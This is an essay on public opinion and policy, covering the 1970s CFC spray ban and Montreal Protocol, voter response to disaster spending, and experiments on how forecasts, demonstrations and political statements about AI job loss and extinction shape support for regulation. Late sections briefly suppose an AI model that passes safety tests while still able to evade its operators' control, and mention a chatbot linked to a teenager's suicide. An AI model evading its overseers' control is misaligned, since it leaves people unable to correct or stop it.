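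In *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that CFC emissions from sprays fell 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Sunstein says that Americans cut their demand for sprays by more than half. The EPA figure doesn't show how much of the drop in emissions consumers caused, because emissions also fall when a company puts a different gas in the same can. SC Johnson, which makes household sprays, stopped using CFCs in June 1975. According to the company's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, its chief executive said only that its scientists thought the hypothesis "may be possible".

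In September 1976, the National Academy of Sciences estimated that emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone (range 2% to 20%). It thought restrictions would almost certainly be necessary one day, but that a two-year delay would do little harm, perhaps causing fewer than five deaths a year, over a century later. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still announced a phaseout within a month. Hoffmann and Klauder explain in *Fluorocarbons*, the FDA's 1978 impact statement, that its commissioner agreed more research would help but saw no reason to wait for it when the sprays were mere conveniences.

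Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to let the EPA regulate substances that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger health, so the agency didn't need proof. From October 1978, before anyone had confirmed a loss of ozone, companies could no longer make CFCs for most sprays, though regulators exempted some medical inhalers and other essential products.

### The hole and the Montreal Protocol

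In 1982, before the evidence grew stronger, a new Academy report suggested that the threat might be smaller than scientists had thought. Members of the US delegation to international talks said that they would not have banned the sprays if they had known this in 1977. The government left refrigerators, air conditioners and other uses alone. Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning* calls this a "wait-and-see" policy. From 1983, however, the government pressed other countries to copy its spray ban, which would cost Americans almost nothing extra.

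In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which called for cooperation on research but required no cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% between 1957 and 1984. This was the first measurement of severe damage, and the loss was far beyond natural variation.

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had once called the theory "purely speculative", but in 1986 it backed an international freeze on emissions as a precaution. The US Senate voted 80–2 in 1987 to ask President Reagan for aggressive action. His economic advisers calculated that the benefits of preventing skin cancer deaths would far exceed the cost of controls. According to a Macmillan textbook, about two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and committed to cutting CFCs.

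The boycott, the American ban and the Vienna Convention all came before the ozone hole was reported, so they didn't depend on its discovery. Montreal's binding cuts may have. Sunstein argues that the vivid discovery transformed the negotiations. But in the talks that began in December 1986, a year and a half after the report, the European Community still wanted to "wait and learn". The American analysis also relied on a forecast of more than five million extra skin cancer deaths by 2165, since nobody had traced any cancers to ozone loss. The discovery probably hastened the treaty, but substitutes for CFCs were improving at the same time, so we can't tell from the timing whether it was indispensable.

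Even after the ozone hole was discovered, ozone depletion was not a leading public worry. In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Pielke cites a US poll from December 1987 and January 1988 in which it ranked fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems, with fewer than half of Americans seriously concerned about it. The issue could evidently win 80 votes in the Senate without being a top public concern.

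### Why did Americans act so early?

One explanation is that spray cans were so familiar. Time's *Ozone Alert* described them as uniquely American and noted that people used them for almost everything, from deodorants to oven cleaners. Anyone worried about ozone could simply stop buying them.

Sunstein emphasises that people can easily picture skin cancer and the loss of a "protective shield". Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) makes a similar point in disputing that ozone depletion was a more immediate danger than climate change. Both threatened future harm, but people already knew and feared cancer.

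Sunstein's other explanation is that giving up sprays cost very little. In its 1977 announcement of the proposed ban, the Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that products without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less. The EPA expected the industry to lose $169–267 million a year for four years, but consumers to save $58–240 million a year. Some of the replacement gases were highly flammable, however, and pumps gave a coarser spray.

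Refrigerators and air conditioners used the same chemicals as aerosol sprays, and so posed the same threat to the ozone layer and the same cancer risk, but Americans didn't give them up and the government didn't restrict them for another decade. Fear of cancer and the simple image of a shield were apparently not enough to prompt action when there was no cheap substitute.

Cheap substitutes weren't enough either. Europeans also bought sprays and got skin cancer, but according to Sunstein most were fairly indifferent to the ozone question. Industries warned of lost jobs and pressured European governments, which settled for voluntary codes. Britain also earned a lot from exporting CFCs. These economic interests explain the governments' caution better than the public's indifference, which is most likely because Europe had less of the intense publicity that Americans got.

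Pielke doubts that public opinion drove the policy. In his account, Congress made progress by starting with "nonessential uses", which had ready substitutes, and the threat of regulation then encouraged companies to develop others. DuPont had identified a leading replacement by 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. He also notes that newspapers ran very few ozone stories between 1977 and 1985. But a poll from the end of 1987 and a story count that starts in 1977 can't show that people were uninterested in 1975, when sales were falling. The public probably mattered more for the spray ban than for the treaty.

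A guest post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog (2012) disputes a different part of Sunstein's account, accusing him of rewriting history by claiming that the United States backed the treaty because of a cost-benefit calculation. Whichever account of the treaty is right, the spray boycott is weak evidence that people will make sacrifices to prevent an unseen harm, because most boycotters could save money by switching products.

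### Do voters reward preparation?

Preparing for natural disasters costs money up front. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied whether American voters reward presidents for this preparation. They combined county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in the three years before each election. The spending included relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops and grants for clearing debris, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning.

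Their model was roughly:

incumbent party's vote share = county's usual level + national swing + *a* × damage + *b* × ln(relief per person + 1) + *c* × ln(preparedness per person + 1) + *d* × party's previous share

With the first two terms, the model compares each county with itself in other elections, after adjusting for the national result. The logarithms mean that an extra dollar matters less where spending is already high.

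Relief spending won votes for the president's party. The estimate of *b* was 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person would gain the party 0.454 × ln(11 ÷ 2), or about 0.8 percentage points. Preparedness spending won no votes, as the estimate of *c* was slightly negative, and even the top of its 95% interval implies a gain of only about 0.1 points for the same increase in spending. Relief wasn't distributed at random, and counties that had supported the president's party got more of it. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for previous votes, but a government might also send money where it expects to gain support.

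Federal spending followed the votes:

| Spending per person before the election of | 1988 | 1992 | 1996 | 2000 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | $5.00 | $7.20 | $37.42 | $34.50 | $68.18 |
| Preparedness | $1.41 | $1.00 | $1.11 | $1.59 | $0.53 |

The last preparedness figure would be $3.55 with firefighting grants, but most of those were for terrorism.

Healy and Malhotra estimated how spending more on preparedness affected the damage counties later suffered. A 1% increase in spending over two election cycles, costing about $6.7 million nationally, reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in that cycle. Flood defences keep reducing damage in later cycles, though they wear out and later savings are worth less today. Assuming 6% annual depreciation and 4% interest, each dollar saves about $15 in total.

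That figure is uncertain, since the 95% interval around the 0.105% estimate implies total savings of about $3 to $27 per dollar. It is also an average, and the next dollar would save less if governments had already paid for the most urgent projects. Even $3 would be a good return, but voters gave presidents no reason to pursue it.

### What voters might be missing

Several of the study's results count against one obvious explanation, that voters are impatient. Voters responded to relief about as much when it came early in the three years as when it came just before the election. They also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the problem wasn't just that a later president got the credit. They didn't respond any more to large projects.

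Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while collective relief such as debris removal did not. Perhaps voters reward direct payments, and preparedness spending wins no votes because it usually funds collective projects such as levees. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether paying people to strengthen their own roofs would win votes.

Voters may also not know what preparation can achieve. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study that concluded people oppose this spending because they lack information or have misconceptions about its advantages over relief, not because they haven't experienced disasters themselves.

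Voters can support preparedness, such as better levees, and still choose a president for other reasons. In 2006, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Support reached 67% in Los Angeles County, although most of the planned spending would not directly benefit its residents. Engineers had long warned about the state's levees. Californians acted before a disaster in their own state, but only after seeing one elsewhere. The campaign for the measure invoked Hurricane Katrina, which had flooded New Orleans the year before.

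That kind of attention may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The fall in concern was probably smaller than the gap between those figures, because the questions were different and engineers had finished some repairs by then.

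### Impatience or doubt?

People can prefer a benefit now to one in forty years for two quite different reasons:

value today = size of benefit × chance that it arrives × discount for having to wait

Suppose a voter is perfectly patient but thinks a government has a 2% chance each year of abandoning a programme. She gives the programme a 90% chance of surviving five years and a 45% chance of surviving forty, so she values a benefit that arrives in forty years half as much as the same benefit in five. A voter who trusts the government completely but discounts the future by 2% a year would make nearly the same choice. Researchers can't distinguish these two voters by asking how long they are willing to wait.

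Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, varied how certain the benefit seemed in order to separate the explanations. They described a reform of Social Security, the US public pension system, that would raise taxes and trim benefits now to prevent much larger tax rises and benefit cuts later. They told a random half of respondents that the crisis would otherwise come in five years and the other half that it would come in forty. Support was nearly 20% higher for the nearer benefit, according to their summary, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013).

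Jacobs and Matthews also assured some people that the government could easily make the change, calling it a "simple matter of bookkeeping". This greatly reduced the gap in support between five and forty years. If impatience had caused the gap, the assurance shouldn't have reduced it, since the wait was just as long. The delay mattered only to people with little trust in government. Jacobs and Matthews found little evidence that respondents cared less about the future or worried about dying before the benefits came. But they did not randomly assign trust, so distrustful people may have differed in other ways. Later experiments have not always found that trust makes this difference.

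In follow-up studies, Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment if the law reserved the money for that purpose in a trust fund. They were also more willing to pay a higher fuel tax for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the project, even though neither change made the benefits arrive sooner.

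## AI and jobs: forecast dates, demonstrations and political statements

Jacobs and Matthews found that more Americans backed a pension reform when told that the crisis was five years away than when told it was forty years away. Mass job loss from AI seems a good subject for a similar experiment, because it is only partly visible so far, experts disagree about when it will come, and nearly everyone knows what losing a job would mean. Three teams have tried to change people's views of it, one with a forecast date, one with a demonstration and one with a politician's statement.

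### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The predicted year was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group got no date. All respondents then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's. They also rated their worry and their support for several policies, including limits on automation, money for retraining, and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

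The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that nearer forecast dates generally raised neither worry about losing work nor support for the policies. Taken together, the three groups given a forecast date were more worried about technological unemployment than the fourth group, which was given none, but they were no more supportive of policy. *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), also from UC Merced, reports that only the 2060 message significantly raised worry by itself.

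If closeness creates worry, the most distant date should have worked worst. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 was simply more believable. In early 2024, a nurse who read that AI would replace nurses within two years could look around her ward and dismiss the idea, while 36 years leaves time for almost anything. On this account, worry depends on two things:

worry = how likely the forecast seems × how bad the loss would be at that date

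Suppose the nurse rates losing her job in 2026 as 10 out of 10 for badness and losing it in 2060 as 4. If she gives the first forecast a 10% chance and the second 50%, her worry (badness times probability) is 1.0 for 2026 and 2.0 for 2060. She worries more about the later loss, even though it would be less bad, because she thinks it is more likely.

The account is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test how credible people found the forecasts. Another difficulty is that someone aged 31 in 2024 will be 67 in 2060, so for most of the sample, the believable forecast was about other people's jobs. They may have been worried for their children or for the country. As a doctoral student, the economist Ladreit tested a message about automation and found that it raised Americans' anxiety about the country's jobs but not about their own occupations.

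The 2060 and 2026 messages may also have had nearly the same effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a message had to raise worry by about 0.11 SD to count as significant. The 2060 message could have raised it by 0.13 SD and the 2026 message by 0.09 SD, in which case only the first would be significant even though the two effects hardly differed. The safer conclusion is that hearing experts predict job losses worries people a little, and that the date matters less than campaigners might expect.

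### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

A study's size sets the smallest effect that it has a good chance (80%) of detecting:

smallest detectable effect in SD = 2.8 × √(1 ÷ people in one group + 1 ÷ people in the other)

With two groups of 610, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect is 0.16 SD, or 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about a policy that half of people favour. Comparing all 1,830 people who got a date with the 610 who didn't lowers the figure to 0.13 SD, or about 6.5 points. So the experiment is good evidence against a big shift in support. But a message that raised support by 4 points could decide a close referendum, and a comparison of one date with the control group would have missed an effect of that size about 70% of the time.

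The forecast dates also had little effect on when people expected job losses to come. The experiment therefore can't show what people would want if they did come to expect mass unemployment in two years. The Texas study of climate messages has the same limitation, because its local disaster story failed to make climate change feel closer.

Some respondents may have already felt at risk. A more recent survey by Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that US workers, on average, saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they used AI at work.

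A forecast can change people's policy views if it is about them. The economists Golin and Rauh told workers the probability of job loss in their own occupation. This changed how high the workers wanted taxes and handouts to be, and they said they were more likely to join a union, but it did not affect their plans to retrain or change occupation. Most of the effect came from workers who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought. Like the lesson on how fast COVID-19 cases double, this forecast corrected a specific mistake. A forecast date for the whole economy can correct people's beliefs only if they trust it more than their own guess.

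A forecast that gives a date can also be proven wrong when the date passes. AI has not replaced most teachers or nurses by 2026, and if a campaign had predicted that it would, the campaign would now have trouble getting people to take a forecast for 2030 seriously.

### ChatGPT doing the viewer's own job

Believing a demonstration requires less trust than believing a forecast. For *What if you see it?*, Gallego, Anelli and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 6,000 workers in Germany, Italy and the United States, in 98 occupations directly exposed to generative AI. Some watched a video of ChatGPT doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. An accountant, for example, could judge whether ChatGPT had done the work properly.

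On average, the video made people more optimistic about what the technology would do, though a substantial share felt more threatened. Palm and colleagues' 2024 survey had found that people who used tools such as ChatGPT were less concerned about AI, but couldn't show whether using them was the reason. This experiment assigned the video at random, so it is evidence that seeing AI in action can make people more positive about it.

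The video increased support for AI regulation and automation taxes among workers it made feel more threatened, and reduced support for both among workers it made more optimistic. A later summary of the study, Gallego's *What if you see it?* (2026), lists the same split on trade protection and on codetermination, which gives employees a say in running their company.

The study's 2025 summary lists redistribution among the policies that threatened workers wanted more of, while its 2026 summary reports effects mainly on AI-specific policies rather than the traditional welfare state. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) also describes the study as finding no effect on classic redistribution. The later summary probably reflects a fuller analysis, so an effect on redistribution is doubtful at best. The lack of an effect would make sense if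 threatened workers mainly want to keep their jobs and don't see benefit payments as a substitute.

The researchers used principal stratification, which sorts people by how the video would change their outlook and then estimates its effect on each type. They could not simply compare threatened viewers with everyone in the control group, because many of those viewers would have felt threatened without the video. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the video, so sorting people this way requires assumptions that a plain comparison of averages doesn't.

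The averages alone could be very misleading, though. Suppose the video makes 30% of viewers more threatened and raises their support for regulation by 8 points, makes 45% more optimistic and lowers their support by 6 points, and leaves the rest unmoved:

average change = 0.30 × 8 − 0.45 × 6 = −0.3 points

The video changed the views of three-quarters of the audience, but a poll would show no overall effect because the changes went in opposite directions. This closely resembles the possibility, raised in an earlier section, that a chart of AI progress would lead one viewer to support a pause in AI development and another to invest in it. A campaigner who showed such videos to everyone would gain opponents as well as supporters. Some of those supporters might also favor what the researchers call "backlash" parties, since threatened workers became more favorable to them too.

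### A politician's statement

A politician can tell people what to make of the technology, which the video did not do. Battiston and colleagues tested political statements about AI on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The balanced one called the future uncertain, described both possibilities, and promised both to protect workers and to promote AI and automation.

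In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign one of three online petitions, each matching one of the three statements. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Gives job losses as an argument | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
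| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The 6.7-point rise is about 0.14 SD. Menon and Zhang's experiment would have had only a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect that size when comparing a single date with the control group, so the statement's effect may not have been much larger than the dates' effect. Their comparison of all three dates with the control group would have had about an 85% chance, so the dates probably had a somewhat smaller effect than the statement.

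Politicians seem to find it easier to persuade people that the government should act on AI than to persuade them which policies it should adopt. When participants chose from a list of measures, all three statements slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, redistribution and education. Since even the optimistic statement had this effect, reading anything about AI may lead people to select more measures. The content of the statements did matter for a tax on robots, which was more popular after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one, and for tax credits for innovation, where support rose by more than 3 points after the optimistic and balanced statements.

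Two-thirds of the control group already expected AI to reduce employment, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. The statement did not clearly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own job to technology. Demand for action therefore rose without a clear increase in perceived personal risk, which counts against the idea that communicators must make a danger feel personal before people will support action on it.

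The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where the increase could be due to chance. If the effect were the same in Italy and Germany, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, although the researchers describe their findings as similar across the three countries. A campaign's success in Italy would therefore be a poor guide to how one would do in Germany.

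Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, and some dropped out at this step, especially younger and less educated people. The control group had no statement and so didn't face these questions. Reweighting the groups to correct for the dropouts made the main results slightly stronger, so the dropouts probably don't explain the results.

About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences between the groups in demand for intervention. With about 750 people per group, the follow-up had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, but it could not reliably distinguish an effect that had faded by half from one that had disappeared.

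### From intention to signature

Nearly 43% of participants said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% of the full sample then signed one on Change.org.

Some of the gap comes from the survey's design. The polling company didn't let the researchers show the petition link when people stated their intention, so it appeared only on the last screen. Signing also meant leaving the survey and acting in public. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that participants wouldn't worry about being identified, which suggests that they saw publicity as an obstacle. Real campaigns face similar obstacles, and most have to find people who haven't just taken a survey about the issue. The researchers' calculation that the 3% would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States is therefore optimistic, because it assumes that every adult would get a personal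 invitation after a paid survey about AI.

Those who signed a petition were more moderate than those who said they would. The balanced petition received 36% of stated intentions in the control group and 52% of actual signatures. The pessimistic petition's share stayed slightly above a third, while the optimistic petition's share fell from 27% to 12%.

The researchers couldn't link signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether the pessimistic statement led anyone to sign. Linking them might not have helped much, because when only 3% of people sign, a comparison of two groups this large can reliably detect an increase only if the rate rises above about 4.2%, a relative increase of 40%.

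Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces people's willingness to mobilise. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements, though the fall was clear only in the United States, at about 5 points for each. The results do not show whether the pessimistic statement raised or lowered willingness to sign petitions, because its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3. The interval allows a rise of 2.7 points, which would be 40% of the statement's effect on demand for intervention, but rules out a rise as large as the full effect.

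"Politicising" is a strong word for a statement by an invented politician, and 84% of participants said the survey didn't seem politically oriented. The study did not test what happens when a real party leader takes a side on AI and the other party responds. The researchers found that the main parties hardly mentioned AI and automation in their social media posts and election programmes. They think parties avoided the issue partly because it drew people towards the middle, which gives a party little to campaign on.

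A smaller experiment gives campaigners more reason to worry. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs gave 400 Americans a description of AI as either replacing jobs or creating them. Those who read that it replaces jobs had less trust in democratic institutions and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. The difference could arise because the first description discouraged people, the second encouraged them, or both. In AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, the researchers warn that a debate focused on job losses could harm democracy, but they also say that the study did not examine the psychological mechanisms. People may see no point in taking part if they think machines will take the jobs whatever anyone does. If so, campaigners need to accompany a frightening message with a believable remedy.

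The balanced statement, which acknowledged that the future was uncertain, had about 60% of the pessimistic statement's effect on demand for intervention. But it made people less willing to sign anything. A campaign that is open about uncertainty may therefore have to accept fewer signatures, at least until it finds a way to persuade people to sign despite that uncertainty.

### Comparing the three messages

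The three messages gave people different parts of an argument and left them to fill in the rest:

| Message | What it gave people | What they had to supply | Effect on policy views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date for job losses | When the harm would come | Trust in the forecasters | No clear change |
| Video of ChatGPT | Evidence that AI can do the task | Whether that is good or bad for them | Up among the threatened, down among the optimistic |
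| Pessimistic statement | A judgement that the effects are bad, and a promise to act | Trust in the politician | More demand for intervention, little on specific measures |

The messages can't be ranked from these results, because Gallego and colleagues studied workers in exposed occupations while the other two teams surveyed adults in general, and each team asked different policy questions. The pattern suggests showing people the video and then having someone explain why a particular law would help, a combination none of the teams tried. The video would address doubts about whether AI can do the work, and the explanation might keep some viewers from concluding that it is purely good news.

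### Do job policies stand in for policies against catastrophe?

People who expect AI to cause mass unemployment often expect it to escape human control too. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 Swedes in 2024 which developments AI would bring. Overall, 41% expected mass unemployment and 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. The researchers then grouped people who gave similar answers. In the largest group, which was optimistic, 21% expected mass unemployment and 11% expected uncontrollable machines. In the next largest, the figures were 70% and 65%.

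If the two answers are unrelated within each group, as the researchers assume in their model, about half of those who expect mass unemployment also expect uncontrollable machines, compared with fewer than a quarter of everyone else. A campaign about jobs would therefore reach about as many people who are open to a warning about catastrophe as people who aren't. Only a quarter of those invited answered the survey, and the researchers asked them what they expected, not which policies they wanted.

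The policies overlap less than the fears do. Retraining and a basic income help people who have lost their jobs to AI but do nothing to control a powerful system. A tax on automation might slow investment in AI by making it less profitable, but it would apply to harmless warehouse robots as well as dangerous models. Codetermination could give employees a veto over how their firm uses AI, but little influence over what a laboratory in another country builds. "AI regulation" could mean compulsory testing of the most capable models or a ban on automated layoffs.

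Protecting jobs can conflict with keeping AI under control. Research that made AI systems follow instructions reliably would reduce the danger of losing control of them, but it would also make them better replacements for workers. Someone who supports AI regulation to save her job might have good reason to oppose funding that research.

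## Warnings that AI could cause human extinction

Campaigners who fear an AI catastrophe have to choose between warning people about it directly and starting with harms that people already recognise. The choice matters because someone who supports AI regulation to save her job may not want the rules that would prevent a catastrophe. The strongest evidence for starting with present harms is an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans by Trippenbach and colleagues, which measured which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Of the six themes tested, extinction did worst, and jobs and children did best.

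The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI; Blue State, a campaigning agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a policy think tank. These organisations have an interest in concluding that better messages can build a movement. But the researchers say extinction warnings moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want those warnings to fail.

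### How the messages competed

The researchers wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and extinction. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question displayed four messages chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

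Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance probably had little effect on the overall order. The extinction message ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

It is less certain how well the 18 messages represent their themes. One of the three mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored so poorly that it lowered the score for the whole theme. Three different extinction messages might also have scored higher or lower.

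The scores are also purely relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the average score is always zero. Suppose a message about jobs would get 6 people in 1,000 to sign a petition and a message about extinction would get 5. If participants could sense that difference, jobs would win every time the two appeared together, just as it would if the figures were 60 and 5. The test had no control group that saw no message, and nobody had to sign anything. In the petition experiment described earlier, most people who said they would sign never did.

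The team's focus groups give another reason for caution. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely saw their own job as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore be the most compelling of the four tested and still lead people to retrain rather than protest.

Trippenbach and colleagues also studied online searches. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, but searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. They rose in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had been talking to a chatbot. This is decent evidence that a tragedy can interest people in regulation when an expert warning doesn't, but the researchers acknowledge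 that searches are volatile and may not predict lasting political activity.

### Why might extinction be a weak message?

The researchers offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with anything unconnected to their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three applies in the case of AI.

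The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their self-esteem and their culture's view of the world. If so, people who hear that AI could kill everyone might defend themselves by dismissing the message. A classic result from the theory, as described in *Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, is that reminders of one's own death strengthen one's cultural identity. For *Many Labs 4* (2019), researchers at 21 laboratories tried to reproduce this result with 2,220 participants and failed under every condition they tested. A later reanalysis, summarised in Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, processed the same data in many ways, and most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) pooled their own experiments in *Not so terrifying after all?* and also found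 no effect, though they could not rule out that recruiting people online explained this.

One part of the theory has stronger support. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, 2025), a study of 3,447 people at 22 laboratories, confirmed that researchers can bring death-related thoughts to mind, especially if they measure those thoughts immediately. So a warning about extinction probably makes people think of death. It is more doubtful that such thoughts make people defensive. None of these experiments tested whether people turn away from warnings about AI. People might do so for another reason, but terror management theory is now a poor basis for expecting it.

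The second explanation is the exponential growth bias discussed earlier, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the low ranking of the extinction messages.

The personal connection explanation fits the success of messages about children better than it fits some other results. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded especially strongly to messages about jobs, although most of them have few working years left. They may have been thinking of their families. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about mental health, even though far more people have first-hand knowledge of mental health problems.

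Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a case that seems not to fit their explanation. The 1983 television film *The Day After* moved the public even though no viewer had lived through a nuclear war. They reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is plausible, but counting photographs of a distant city as "personal experience" makes the explanation hard to test.

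A simpler explanation is that people don't believe the warning. In the survey of voters and experts described in the opening section, both groups thought a collapse of civilisation would be terrible but unlikely. If disbelief is the obstacle, campaigners need better evidence for the warning rather than a less frightening subject.

Disbelief can't fully explain why so few voters treat AI as a top issue, though. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% expected extinction without ranking AI that high. These rounded figures imply that about 7% of the voters who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else, so expecting extinction hardly seems to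 have affected voters' priorities. They may have thought it was far off, seen nothing a government could do about it, or given the pollster an answer they didn't hold very firmly.

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk, and that around 60% of people were worried about losing control of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival in September 2026. The questions differed, so the 13-point gap doesn't measure a rise, but public concern no longer looks stagnant.

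### From present harms to policies against catastrophe

Even if messages about jobs and children recruit more people, those people may ask for policies that do nothing about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues think such policies can lead to ones that do address it. Outrage over chatbots and suicide, for example, could produce laws requiring safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same laws and institutions against larger dangers. The researchers compare this to how worries about dirty air, wildlife and energy supplies merged into environmental policy.

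They also say this might not happen, since politicians could settle for age limits on chatbots and declare the problem solved. How much a law helps also depends on its details. A law requiring companies to test how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager would create useful things, namely inspectors and a legal duty to test. But a model could pass every such test and still be capable of evading its operators' control. Persuading legislators to add tests for that would still require the argument about catastrophe.

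ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI, refuses to support measures that don't address extinction, such as a moratorium on AI data centres. In its 2025 impact report, ControlAI argues that countries won't make the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence unless they understand why they should. The argument is strongest for policies that require sacrifices only the danger of extinction could justify, because their supporters will eventually have to hear about that danger. A voter who worries about her children using chatbots has a reason to support audits, but not to give up a new medicine or accept slower economic growth.

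### The case for saying it directly

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that cautious messages can do harm, because people notice when a campaigner's request doesn't match her stated fears. He cites SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and argues that someone who truly thought everybody might die would be unlikely to ask for that.

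People may have made the same kind of inference about phone masts, when they judged how dangerous the masts were by the precautions taken against them. Suppose that 10% of campaigners who expect extinction would ask only for annual reports, compared with 50% of campaigners who have other motives. Hearing a campaigner ask only for annual reports then cuts a listener's odds that the campaigner is sincere to a fifth of what they were.

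The bill passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed it. One person who helped draft it concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares concluded that its supporters should have talked about extinction, because politicians thought the bill was an attempt to protect big companies from competition. He accepts that the veto is consistent with both views, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

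Soares's main evidence is the response to a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before publication, they asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares also reports that few of the celebrities they emailed replied, and that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. The endorsements show that some serious people will publicly endorse a blunt warning after seeing a book-length argument for it, but they are little evidence of how a voter would react to the same claim in a leaflet.

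ControlAI has better evidence because it counts what politicians do in public. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) recounts her briefings with more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies between late 2024 and May 2025. One in three publicly backed the group's campaign, although people had told her at the outset that no politician would sign anything so strongly worded. She shows lawmakers the 2023 statement and the names of the Nobel laureates and AI company heads who signed it, because listeners would ask her for proof if she simply asserted that AI could cause extinction.

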